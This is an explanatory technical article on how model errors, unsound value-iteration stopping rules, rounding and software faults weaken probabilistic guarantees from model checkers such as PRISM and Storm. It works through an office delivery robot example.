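# How model errors and failed assumptions undermine probabilistic guarantees for planning systems

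## What a probabilistic guarantee for a planner says and what it assumes

Planning systems choose actions in advance for machines such as delivery robots, underwater vehicles and cloud servers. The same action can have different outcomes, because a door may be closed or a corridor full of people. A probabilistic planner therefore works from a model that lists the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities. Some planners also attach a guarantee to the plan, which is a proved or computed bound on the probability or expected cost of an outcome, for instance that the robot will complete its task with probability 0.73. The bound applies to the model, and no computation on the model can establish whether it also holds for the real machine.

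### Models, policies and the numbers computed from them

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a finite set of states, one of them initial, a finite set of actions, a transition function P, and a reward or cost for each action in each state. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The states s′ with probability above zero form the support of the action. An MDP has no memory beyond its current state, so if it matters later that a robot has already tried a door, the modeller must include that fact in the state.

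Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues give a small example in their conference slides, *Probabilistic Planning with Formal Performance Guarantees for Mobile Service Robots*. A robot has to drive from one waypoint to another and look for a mug there. The drive takes 17 seconds and succeeds with probability 0.9. The search takes 80 seconds and finds the mug with probability 0.3. The robot's overall probability of finding the mug is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the expected time is 17 + 0.9 × 80 = 89 seconds, because the search never starts one time in ten.

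Here each state has only one action. In general there are several, and a policy is a rule that picks one, based either on the current state alone or on the history so far. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which moves from state to state at random. If the policy π depends only on the current state, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′).

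The reachability probability is the chance that a run of this chain ever enters a given set of target states. Call it x(s) for a run that starts in s. It equals 1 in a target state and 0 in any state from which no path leads to a target. Everywhere else it is the weighted average over the next states:

x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′)

Taking the maximum of the right-hand side over all available actions gives the highest probability any policy can achieve. The expected cost obeys a similar equation, with the cost of the current action added on the right. Value iteration, the usual way to solve such equations, starts from a guess and applies them repeatedly.

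Many tasks involve more than reaching a place. An example from the slides is to reach the living room without going through the bedroom. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such tasks with operators that mean "next", "eventually" and "until". Planners for tasks that end use LTL's co-safe fragment, the formulas that a finite run can satisfy whatever happens afterward. Software translates the formula into a small automaton that tracks the robot's progress through the task, and combines it with the MDP. The robot completes the task when it reaches one of a set of states in the combined model, so the equation above still applies.

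Probabilistic model checking computes such probabilities and expected costs by analyzing the model numerically. PRISM, an established tool, takes a text file describing the model, along with a property written in temporal logic. For the property P<0.01 [ F "error" ], it returns true if the chance of ever reaching an error state is below one percent, and false otherwise. With P=? in place of P<0.01, it returns the probability itself. For an MDP, it can also return the policy that maximizes or minimizes the probability. Storm is another mature tool of the same kind. A related technique, statistical model checking, simulates the model many times and estimates the answer with a stated confidence.

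In an ordinary MDP file, every probability is a single number. If the file gives a door a 0.9 chance of being open, the checker treats 0.9 as exact.

### From coin flips to measured probabilities

That convention was harmless in the field's first applications. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, sorted about 400 application papers by area and year. Early work dealt largely with randomised distributed algorithms, in which processes flip coins to break ties. The designer chooses the odds of each coin, so a model is unlikely to get them wrong. Work on communication protocols came next and introduced models of unreliable radio channels. One analysis of Bluetooth used Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states.

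The range is now much wider. Engineers have used the technique to compare two airbag designs against safety standards and to estimate the reliability of an industrial control system with more than 100 components. Cloud operators can use it to decide at run time how many servers to keep on. Other researchers have learned models from data on football matches or patients with insulin pumps and then checked those models. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear shift from verifying finished designs to generating policies, most visibly in robotics. In one sea trial, underwater vehicles that collected data from sensor networks did better with generated policies than with the existing hand-designed ones.

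The 400 papers come from the bibliography of a single tool, PRISM, so they indicate what researchers work on but are a poor guide to how many deployed systems rely on the results. The sea trial is evidence that the policies were good, but it doesn't establish that the probabilities attached to them were accurate, since a planner with badly wrong probabilities can still outperform a worse planner.

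Biologists often do not know the mechanism they are studying, so they check a hypothesised model and compare the output with laboratory experiments, looking for disagreements that would count against the model. By contrast, a robot operator who reads "0.73" off a screen treats the output as a guarantee about what will happen, and may never compare it with what the robot does.

### An office robot, from map to policy

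*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019), the journal paper behind the slides, describes a planner that ran on robots in offices and a care home. The team's stated aim was to build a model accurate enough for the formal guarantees to be meaningful in the real world.

The designer first draws a topological map over the robot's floor plan. Its nodes are the places that matter and its edges are direct drives between them. Each edge specifies the driving behaviour to use, such as ordinary laser-based navigation or a special routine for narrow doors. An edge through a door also has a guard, an action the robot must complete first, such as checking that the door is open.

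The robot then gathers data while it works. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission Planning for Mobile Robots with Probabilistic Guarantees* explains that the simple map makes this practical, because the robot can record whether it got across between each pair of neighbouring nodes and how long it took. Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues (2015), in *Now or later?*, presented a method for predicting the success of navigation actions from such long-term records. The prediction depends on the time of day. In an illustration by Lacerda and colleagues, a drive from node v3 to node v4 at nine in the morning ends at v4 with probability 0.7. With probability 0.2 the robot swerves around people and ends up at node v0, and with probability 0.1 it gets stuck and needs help. The expected time is 8.5 seconds. If the staff kitchen is nearby, the same drive at lunchtime might succeed with probability 0.6,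 fail with probability 0.4 and take 12 seconds.

Researchers choose which events to log as failures. In the 2019 model, a robot that needs human help has failed. An earlier analysis, reproduced in Lacerda and colleagues' slides, counted help from a passer-by as part of normal operation, so the chance of success rose when the office was busy. The same crowd can therefore raise or lower the "probability of success", depending on how failure is defined.

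To plan a task, the software builds an MDP from the predictions for a single time t. Each state records the robot's location and whether each door is open, blocked or unchecked. The solver, which the team built into PRISM, optimises three objectives in strict order of priority. It first maximises the probability of completing the task, then maximises how much of the task gets done if completion becomes impossible, and finally picks the fastest of the remaining policies. On the robot, an executor looks up the action for the current state, calls the matching skill, and uses the result to determine the next state.

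For a delivery task in a building of more than 2,000 square metres, with 94 map nodes and four doors, the combined model had 16,672 states, and going from map to executable policy took under seven seconds. The team reports no comparison of predicted and observed success for that task.

### Three rooms and three doors

For their worked example Lacerda and colleagues use a mock-up floor with six rooms. The robot starts at v3 and has to visit three of them. It also has to stay out of v0, where it might block a fire exit. The formula is:

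(¬at_v0 U at_v1) ∧ (¬at_v0 U at_v6) ∧ (¬at_v0 U at_v18)

The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until", so each bracket requires the robot to reach one room and to avoid v0 until it does. (The paper's list of nodes for this map stops at v15, so v18 looks like a misprint, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.) The formula is a little weaker than the English version, which says the robot should always avoid v0. Under the formula, the robot could stop in front of the fire exit after reaching the third room, and the task would still count as complete. Requiring the robot to avoid v0 permanently would take an "always" operator, which the co-safe fragment does not have.

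In the model, each door is open with probability 0.9 and checking it takes 0.01 seconds. Every drive succeeds except the direct one from v3 to v4, which ends in v0 with probability 0.2. The driving times come from rough distances and an assumed constant speed.

The resulting policy goes round the risky edge, by way of v10. Using that edge even once before the last room would cut the probability of success by a factor of 0.8, and the planner ranks success above speed. With the detour, only the doors can go wrong. The robot succeeds if all three are open:

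0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Taking the direct drive once would have lowered this to 0.8 × 0.729 = 0.583. When the robot meets a closed door, it goes to the nearest room it has not yet visited.

The expected time is 17.27 seconds, and this figure needs some care. PRISM's standard definition makes the expected cost of reaching a target infinite whenever the chance of reaching it is below 1. Lacerda and colleagues avoid this by stopping the clock at the point where the robot can make no further progress, whether or not it has finished the task. So 17.27 seconds is the average length of an outing. For outings that succeed the average is 18.27 seconds. For those that fail it is 14.58, since a robot that finds a door closed has less left to do. The three figures fit together:

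0.729 × 18.27 + 0.271 × 14.58 = 13.32 + 3.95 = 17.27

The agreement only confirms that the arithmetic is consistent, because the method calculates the failure time from this same equation, given the other values. None of these numbers required timing a robot.

### The guarantee as a conditional

The theorem is that in this MDP, under this policy, the probability of completing the task is 0.729. That number also holds for the robot deployed in the office if all of the following are right.

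- The solver. The reported value has to be the true value for the model. With three doors, anyone can check it on paper. With 16,672 states nobody can.
- The transition probabilities. Each door really has to be open 90 percent of the time at that hour.
- The durations. The 17.27 seconds depend on a robot that moves at constant speed, though the 0.729 does not.
- The structure of the model. Multiplying 0.9 by itself assumes that the doors are independent. If everyone shuts their door during the same meeting, the product is wrong even though each 0.9 is right. The model also leaves out failures in the doorway. Elsewhere in the paper, Lacerda and colleagues give a door crossing a 0.99 chance of success, and three such crossings would take 0.729 down to about 0.707.
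- The constancy of the environment. The probabilities stay frozen at time t for the whole run, and a door that the robot has found open stays open. Lacerda and colleagues say themselves that this often fails where people share the building, and they describe a variant in which the robot forgets that a door was open as soon as it has used it.

A model mismatch is any difference between the verified model and the deployed system that affects the guaranteed quantity. More generally, Fentanes and colleagues said that robot plans can only be as good as the predictions behind them.

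If the doors are open only 80 percent of the time and everything else in the model is correct, the same policy succeeds with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The proof is still valid, but only for a building whose doors are open 90 percent of the time. An error of ten percentage points in the input produces an error of almost 22 points in the output because the door probability is multiplied three times. With six rooms to visit, the predicted probability of success would be 0.531, while the actual probability would be 0.262.

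Small errors also matter if the guarantee is a threshold. If an operator needs a probability of at least 0.7, the model's prediction meets that requirement with some margin, but the real system fails it once the true probability for each door drops below about 0.888.

The time figure is even less help in spotting the problem. A successful outing still takes 18.27 seconds, since the robot drives the same route whenever all the doors are open, but failed outings are shorter and are now more common. If they still averaged 14.58 seconds, the overall mean would fall to about 16.5, and with more doors closed per outing it would probably be lower still. The robot would seem slightly faster to somebody who watched only the average duration.

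A predicted success rate can be right even when the model is wrong, because errors can cancel. For example, three doors that are open with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.853 also give a product of about 0.729. A success rate that matches the prediction is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it seems, and the model's prediction for a task that visits only the third door would be wrong.

### Randomness in the model and ignorance about it

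The figure 0.729 accounts for aleatoric uncertainty, the chance involved in whether the doors will be open this afternoon, which would remain even if we knew every probability exactly. It does not account for doubt about whether 0.9 is the right number. That doubt is epistemic uncertainty, which *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) defines as uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge about the correct model and can in principle be reduced with more information. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) argue that MDPs capture aleatoric uncertainty well enough but fail to account robustly for epistemic uncertainty.

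*Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) splits the variance of an MDP's return into an epistemic part, which is the variance of the expected return across the possible models, and an aleatoric part, which is the average variance within each model. If an operator thinks it equally likely that the doors are open 90 percent or 80 percent of the time, and a completed task scores 1 and a failed one 0, the success probability is either 0.729 or 0.512, with a mean of 0.62. The total variance for a single run is 0.235, of which only 0.012, or 5 percent, is epistemic, so not knowing how often the doors are open adds little to the uncertainty about one delivery.

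Over a hundred runs, by contrast, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the model. If the door probability stays the same throughout and the runs are otherwise independent, the operator should expect either about 73 successes or about 51, depending on that probability. Luck contributes a variance of 22 to the count, and ignorance of the model contributes 118, or about 84 percent of the total. Repetition averages out luck but not a wrong input, which pushes every run in the same direction. This matters because an operator is most likely to rely on the guarantee over many runs.

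The runs also produce data that can reduce the epistemic variance. At least if the true model is among those under consideration and someone feeds the data back into the planner, the epistemic variance tends to zero with unlimited data, while the aleatoric variance need not. Until then, the planner can account for the uncertainty explicitly. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the transition probabilities as random variables and judge a policy by a risk measure applied to its return. They also identify the risk measures for which the usual dynamic programming equations still work, which excludes some. The robust MDPs that Suilen and colleagues survey assume less, because they need only a set of possible transition functions, and a policy is judged by its performance under the worst one.

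## Solvers that stop before reaching the right answer

A model checker can return a wrong number even when every probability in its input is right. Value iteration approaches the answer in small steps, and the usual stopping rule does not ensure that the result is close. An algorithm is sound if its result is always within its stated error of the true value for the model. Standard value iteration is fast and usually accurate, but it is not sound.

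### The stopping rule

To find the highest probability of reaching a target, value iteration gives each target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then updates all the other states again and again:

xₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′)

After k updates, xₖ(s) is the highest probability of reaching the target within k steps. It rises towards the true value without exceeding it. Many models would need infinitely many updates to reach it exactly, so tools stop once the largest change in any state falls below a threshold, typically 10⁻⁶. An absolute rule uses the change itself, and a relative rule divides it by the new value.

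A tiny change between iterations can mean that the values have converged, or that they are changing slowly and are still far from the right answer. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, write that the stopping threshold has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error. Haddad and Monmege had already constructed a counterexample, which Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, cite as proof that the result can be arbitrarily far off however small the threshold.

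In a three-state chain, for example, the system moves at each step from the start to the goal with probability δ/2, to failure with probability δ/2, and otherwise stays at the start. Goal and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. After k updates, value iteration estimates this probability as ½(1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ).

Suppose that δ and the threshold are both 10⁻⁶. The first update raises the value from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁷. This change is below the threshold, so with the absolute rule, the solver stops there and returns 5 × 10⁻⁷ as the probability of an event that happens half the time. With the relative rule, the solver continues, because the first change is 100 percent of the new value. It stops after about 693,000 updates, when the value is near 0.25.

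Chains that move faster give smaller errors. With the threshold still at 10⁻⁶, the results are:

| δ | Absolute rule reports | Relative rule reports | Updates under the relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.4999 | 0.49995 | 920 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.499 | 0.4995 | 6,900 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.49 | 0.495 | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 | 0.455 | 240,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000005 | 0.25 | 693,000 |

When δ is well above the threshold, the error under the absolute rule is roughly the threshold divided by δ. Anyone who knew δ could correct for this, but a model with thousands of states has no single δ.

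Value iteration works from below, so stopping too early makes it report too low a probability. That error is on the safe side when the probability is a robot's chance of success, but it understates the risk when the target is an accident. For example, suppose the goal of the slow chain is relabeled "error" and the solver has to check whether the chance of ever reaching it is below one percent. With δ at 10⁻⁶, the absolute rule leads to the answer "true", although the real chance is 50 percent.

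Established tools have stopped too early. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, gave PRISM and Storm a small MDP whose correct answer is 0.75. With an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the threshold. Tightening the threshold to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, which is much closer, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell whether it is close enough.

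### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege proposed approaching the answer from above as well as from below. Their method, interval iteration, first uses a graph search to find the states that cannot reach the target and fixes their value at 0. It then runs two sequences with the same update, one starting at 0 in all the undecided states and the other at 1. Larger inputs to the update never give smaller outputs, so the true value stays between the two sequences. When they are less than 2ε apart, the algorithm returns the midpoint, which is within ε of the true value.

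On the slow chain, the first update gives a lower value of 0.0000005 and an upper value of 0.9999995. The gap between them after k updates is (1 − δ)ᵏ, so narrowing it to 2 × 10⁻⁶ takes about 13.1 million updates. Quatmann and Katoen report that interval iteration gave a correct result after roughly 300,000 iterations on the MDP that both tools had got wrong.

However, the two sequences do not always converge to the same value. Hartmanns and Kaminski use an example in which the system can move back and forth between two states, s₁ and s₂, indefinitely. The only way out is an action in s₂ that reaches the goal with probability 0.4. In the upper sequence, both states start at 1. Each update sets s₁ to the value of s₂, and s₂ to the larger of 0.4 and the value of s₁, so both stay at 1. The lower sequence converges to 0.4. Any shared value from 0.4 to 1 solves the equations, but only the smallest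 solution is the real probability.

Such a pair is an end component, a set of states in which some policy can keep the system forever while visiting all of them repeatedly. The office robot's map has many end components, because the robot can shuttle between any two nodes joined by a reliable two-way drive without making progress. For the task with three rooms, the lower sequence would rise to 0.729 and the upper one would stay at 1.

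Solvers can fix this by merging each maximal end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) explains that all states in a component have the same maximum probability, because a policy can get from any of them to any other. Merging them therefore preserves that probability. In the example, the gamble is the merged state's only action, and the state's upper value drops to 0.4 at the next update. After merging, interval iteration always terminates. Kohlen and colleagues checked the argument in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which made interval iteration the first sound algorithm for such problems with a machine-checked proof.

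The merging done in preparation changes the model and takes extra memory. Unlike probabilities, which never exceed 1, expected costs such as expected time have no fixed upper limit, so the algorithm has to compute a safe upper starting value from the graph. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, this value is very conservative in practice, and the upper sequence then needs many iterations to come down.

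### Sound value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen get both bounds from information that ordinary value iteration almost provides. After k steps from a state s, let R(s) be the probability that the run has reached the target and U(s) the probability that it is still undecided. The ratio r(s) = R(s) / (1 − U(s)) is then the share of decided runs that ended at the target. For a Markov chain in which every undecided state has U(s) below 1, the true probability x(s) satisfies

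R(s) + U(s) · min r ≤ x(s) ≤ R(s) + U(s) · max r

where the minimum and maximum range over all undecided states.

To prove the upper bound, let m be the highest true probability of reaching the target from any undecided state, and let t be a state that has it. A run from t reaches the target within k steps with probability R(t). With probability U(t), it is in an undecided state after k steps, and its chance of reaching the target from there is at most m. So m ≤ R(t) + U(t) · m, which rearranges to m ≤ r(t), and r(t) is at most the maximum ratio. The proof of the lower bound works the same way.

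On the slow chain, the first update gives R = δ/2 and U = 1 − δ, so the ratio is ½ and both bounds equal 0.5. Interval iteration needed 13.1 million updates on the same chain. The chain is an ideal case because it has only one undecided state, so the smallest and largest ratios coincide. In a larger model the ratios usually differ, and the bounds converge only as the undecided probability shrinks.

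The method extends to MDPs but still needs the merging step to guarantee termination, since a policy that stays inside an end component would keep U at 1 forever. It does not need an upper starting value for expected costs. Quatmann and Katoen implemented it in Storm and measured an average speed-up of about 20 percent on their own benchmarks, much less than one would expect from the slow chain.

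### Optimistic value iteration

Value iteration is usually right, so Hartmanns and Kaminski let it finish and then try to prove its answer. Their optimistic value iteration runs in a loop:

1. Run ordinary value iteration until its usual stopping rule applies. The result is a lower bound v.
2. Guess an upper bound u by raising every value in v slightly, for instance by a factor of 1 + ε.
3. Apply the update to u. If no state's value goes up, u is a true upper bound.
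4. If the guess fails, continue value iteration with a stricter threshold and guess again. If it succeeds but the gap is still too wide, keep updating both bounds.

The test in step 3 works because the update preserves order. The all-zero starting values lie below u, so updating them once gives values below the update of u, which lies at or below u. By the same argument, every later iterate stays below u, and so does their limit, the true value.

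The example with the two hopping states also has a start state. One of its actions leads to s₁. The other reaches the goal with probability 0.1, fails with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.8, so its value is 0.5. With a deliberately coarse threshold of 0.05, value iteration stops at 0.42. The guess is 0.47, and the update raises it to 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.1 = 0.476, so the guess fails. Value iteration resumes with a threshold of 0.008 and stops at about 0.474. The update lowers the new guess from 0.524 to 0.519, and no other state's value rises, so the true value lies between 0.479, the updated lower bound, and 0.519.

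On the slow chain, any guess below 0.5 rises when updated, so this method would reject about 20 guesses and need nearly 14 million updates in all.

Because the guess starts near the answer, optimistic value iteration can skip merging end components when it computes maximum probabilities, though it still needs that step for minimum expected costs. However, it is not guaranteed to terminate. A guess can be a correct upper bound and still fail the test, and in principle guesses could keep failing forever. Hartmanns and Kaminski have seen this only in artificial cases, with guesses their implementation would never make. As a precaution, the program abandons a verification attempt that takes more than ten times as many iterations as the phase before it.

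### What soundness costs

Most measurements come from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a collection of models from various sources, all translated into one exchange format so that different tools can run them. Hartmanns and Kaminski tested ordinary, interval, sound and optimistic value iteration on 47 probability problems and 47 expected-cost problems from the set. They ran all four in mcsta, the model checker of the Modest Toolset, and requested a relative error of at most 10⁻⁶.

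The three sound methods gave the correct answer wherever a reference answer was available. Ordinary value iteration was sometimes wrong, more often on expected costs than on probabilities. It failed on a model that Haddad and Monmege had built to make it fail, but also on ordinary benchmarks.

Optimistic value iteration usually took less than 50 percent longer than ordinary value iteration, which is unsound, and seldom more than twice as long. On many of the problems where it took much longer, ordinary value iteration had given a wrong answer.

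Among the sound methods, none was clearly fastest at computing probabilities with mcsta's standard settings, because building and preparing the model often took longer than the iteration. When all three started from the same fully prepared model and only iteration time was counted, the optimistic method was faster on all but six problems. For expected costs, it was much faster than interval iteration and somewhat faster than sound value iteration, with a few exceptions. The developers of the method ran these tests in their own tool. They left out problems that every method solved within a second, as well as those that ran out of memory or took more than two minutes. The results are good evidence about medium-sized models but provide little evidence about very large ones.

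Interval iteration has since become more attractive, at least for probabilities. Kohlen and colleagues derived an implementation from their machine-checked proof, built it into mcsta, and found it competitive in speed with existing tools on the benchmark set. They also found that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration omits a detail that matters for one of the set's 78 models.

Exact methods avoid the stopping problem. Linear programming finds the smallest values x(s) that satisfy x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every action, with x fixed at 1 in the target. It runs in polynomial time in theory, but Křetínský and colleagues note that it performs poorly on larger models. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and it returns an optimal policy when it finishes. If stopped early, it bounds the answer from one side only. Storm can also run policy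 iteration with exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. Rational search finds a fraction near the result of value iteration and checks whether it solves the equations exactly. Hartmanns and Kaminski report that unlimited-precision arithmetic makes the last two methods too slow for all but relatively small MDPs.

Running value iteration for longer is also an impractical way to get an exact answer. Křetínský and colleagues cite a worst-case bound on the number of steps that is exponential in the size of the model, and some MDPs do need that many.

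### What the tools do by default

The manual for PRISM 4.11 still lists ordinary value iteration as the default for MDPs, with a relative threshold of 10⁻⁶ and a limit of 10,000 iterations. Reaching that limit produces an error.

The limit gives some protection. If someone enters the slow chain as an MDP, every row of the table from δ = 10⁻⁴ downward ends in an error message. Among chains of this kind that finish in time, the worst result is about 0.4992, when δ is near 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. That error is about 1,500 times the threshold but would rarely matter. The protection is easily lost, though, because the natural response to the error message is to raise the limit, and with a limit of one million the chain with δ = 10⁻⁶ returns 0.25. Switching to the absolute rule is worse, because the solver then stops after one update on the same chain, well short of the limit.

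PRISM has options for interval iteration, policy iteration and linear programming. They work only in the engine that stores every state explicitly, and PRISM switches to that engine automatically. A separate option collapses end components for maximum probabilities.

Storm also used value iteration by default in 2018, according to Quatmann and Katoen. A year later, Hartmanns and Kaminski complained that several model checkers still defaulted to this unsound method, and argued that optimistic value iteration left them no excuse. Neither statement shows what current releases of Storm use by default. Mcsta offers interval, sound and optimistic value iteration, but that doesn't show which method is its default. With either tool, the safe course is to select a sound method explicitly and record the choice with the result.

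### The office robot's nested algorithm

The planner of Lacerda and colleagues ranks success above progress and progress above speed, and it enforces this order with a variant of value iteration called nested value iteration. The algorithm stores one value per objective for each state, and uses a lower-ranked value to choose between two actions only if their higher-ranked values are exactly equal. The loop runs until the three sets of values "have converged", but the pseudocode gives no threshold for convergence.

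Lacerda and colleagues' planner cuts the model off where no further progress is possible. They prove that this leaves the best success probability, the greatest expected progress and the lowest expected cost unchanged, and infer that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy. However, the proof treats each objective separately. Its third part concerns the lowest cost over all policies, including those that fail quickly, whereas the algorithm must find the lowest cost among policies that are best on the other two objectives. The proof also gives no bound on the error when the loop stops.

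The cases below come from an analysis of the published pseudocode. Lacerda and colleagues do not discuss them, and nobody has reported them occurring on the robot.

Early stopping does not affect the 0.729 for three rooms. Under the chosen policy, no run returns to an earlier state, so value iteration reaches the exact probability after a finite number of updates. Loops that slow convergence are generally rare with this planner because retries are handled within each skill. If a robot tries a doorway five times, for example, the model treats the five attempts as one action.

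If a model did contain a slow loop, stopping the solver too early could change the policy. Suppose one route leads to the slow chain with δ = 10⁻⁶, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and another leads to a single attempt that succeeds with probability 0.3. When the solver stops, its value for the slow chain is still near zero under the absolute rule and only 0.25 under the relative rule, so the planner picks the single attempt in both cases. The reported 0.3 would be accurate for that policy, so nobody could tell from a record of successes and failures that a better one existed. But a robot model with an average wait of a million steps is far-fetched, and with realistic loops the lost probability would be tiny.

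Near-ties are a more plausible problem, because the strict order of priorities can turn a negligible error in probability into a large loss of time. Imagine two ways to get to a room:

- A doorway that the robot tries once per second. Each try succeeds with probability 0.45, leaves the robot stuck with probability 0.05, and otherwise allows another try. The overall success probability is 0.9 and the expected time is 2 seconds.
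- A detour that takes 60 seconds and succeeds with probability 0.9.

The doorway is better because it has the same success probability as the detour and is 58 seconds faster. But its computed success probability after k updates is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ), which is always below 0.9. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the loop stops after about 20 updates, when this value is roughly 0.899999. The equality test finds no tie, so the algorithm never compares the times and the robot takes the detour. In exact arithmetic, more updates would not correct the policy, because the doorway's value converges to 0.9 without ever reaching it.

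One remedy is to add slack, a tolerance within which two actions count as tied. Lacerda and colleagues say that this would be straightforward but would not change their results significantly, which may well be true for their own maps. But the tolerance would have to be larger than the solver's error, and only a sound method can determine how large that error is.

The starting values for time cause another problem at the doorway. The pseudocode sets the expected time to infinity in every state where the run has not ended. Each update for the doorway computes 1 + 0.5 × ∞, which is still infinity, but the true answer is 2 seconds. So even if the planner detected the tie, it would compare infinity with 60 and still choose the detour. The same problem can occur when a drive sometimes carries the robot off course and every good route onward leads back through the place it came from. The team's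 software may use different starting values from the printed pseudocode.

An operator can still get a trustworthy number for the policy the robot uses. Interval iteration can bound both the success probability and the expected time of the Markov chain produced by that policy. These bounds hold for the model even if the planner has missed a better policy.

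## Rounding errors, software faults and false confidence levels in verification tools

Interval iteration is sound in theory, where every probability is an exact real number, but an implementation can return wrong results because computers round numbers to a fixed length and programmers make coding mistakes. Many tools that simulate the model instead of solving it report a confidence level that their statistical method does not achieve.

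### Rounding near a threshold

Model checkers normally use 64-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about 15 correct decimal digits. Because 0.9 has no finite binary form, the computer stores a number that is too large by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplying the office robot's three door probabilities in this arithmetic gives roughly 0.7290000000000001, the next number the format can hold above its stored value for 0.729. A tool that compares the two will report that the probability of success is greater than 0.729, although it is exactly 0.729.

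A difference of 10⁻¹⁶, though negligible in itself, can do damage when a later calculation depends on the yes-or-no answer. In 2008, Wimmer, Kortus and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Demand for Reliability in Probabilistic Verification* with a six-state Markov chain. The chain reaches its goal either directly, with probability ½, or through three unlikely events in a row, each with probability γ. Otherwise it fails. The total probability of reaching the goal is therefore ½ + γ³. With γ = 10⁻⁶ that is 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸, but the next 64-bit floating-point number above 0.5 is about 10⁻¹⁶ away, so the computer rounds the result to 0.5.

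The property they checked contains another property. The inner one holds in a state if the probability of reaching the goal from there is at most ½, so it is false at the start. The outer one concerns the probability that the chain reaches a state where the inner property holds, passing only through states with a certain label. No state has that label, so this probability is 1 if the inner property holds at the start and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is therefore 0, but PRISM 3.1.1 and MRMC 1.2.2, another widely used model checker of the time, both returned 1.

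This problem doesn't affect the office robot's tasks, because LTL formulas contain no probability thresholds. But rounding can also remove a transition from the model. PRISM's symbolic engine used a library that by default merged stored values less than 10⁻¹² apart. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 10⁻¹³ at each step and otherwise keeps running. It will eventually break down with probability 1. If the library merges 10⁻¹³ with 0, the breakdown disappears from the model, and the computed probability of eventual breakdown is 0.

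### The objection that the inputs are only estimates

According to Wimmer and colleagues, people often play down such errors, arguing that a model's probabilities come from observations and are inexact anyway. They reply that this does not justify an inadequate computation once the modellers have agreed that the values are the most accurate available.

The objection is right that rounding errors are typically much smaller than modelling errors. Misjudging the doors by ten percentage points changed the robot's success probability by almost 22 points, while rounding changes it by 10⁻¹⁶. Even in the six-state chain, a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ in a measured input would flip the correct answer, so an engineer could learn little about a real machine from either 0 or 1.

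However, the objection holds only if a small rounding error stays small, and the example of the machine that breaks down shows that it can grow. There is also a practical reason to side with Wimmer and colleagues. When a robot succeeds less often than predicted, an operator who has a proven bound on the solver's error can rule out the solver and look for the fault in the model.

Wimmer and colleagues suggested a warning that takes little computation. They called it a degree of belief and defined it as the smallest distance between any state's computed probability and the threshold. In the six-state chain this distance is 0, so the user knows not to trust the answer. But the warning depends on the computed values, so it can miss errors caused by stopping the iteration too early. On the slow chain whose true probability is ½, value iteration with the absolute rule returned 0.0000005. Against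 a threshold of 0.01, the degree of belief is about 0.01, which looks like a comfortable margin even though the true probability is on the other side of the threshold.

Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding errors, but it is too slow for large models. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Reliability of Results* reports tests in which it also used too much memory to be practical.

### Rounding outwards

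A remedy that takes less computation is to control the direction of rounding. Modern processors can round the result of an operation up or down. If a solver rounds every operation on its lower bounds down and every operation on its upper bounds up, the true value stays between the two bounds. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) showed how to build a fast model checker on this idea. The method suits interval iteration, which already keeps a lower and an upper bound for each state.

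For the three doors, the solver would replace 0.9 with two stored numbers, one just below 9/10 and one just above. Cubing the lower number while rounding down, and the upper number while rounding up, gives an interval about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ wide that contains 0.729. If the user asks whether the probability is greater than 0.729, the tool must return "unknown". For any threshold outside the interval, its yes or no is certain to be right, provided the rest of the software is correct.

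### Faults in published algorithms and in code

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error in model checkers: rounding, programming bugs, algorithms whose unsoundness has gone unnoticed, and faults in outside software such as commercial linear programming solvers.

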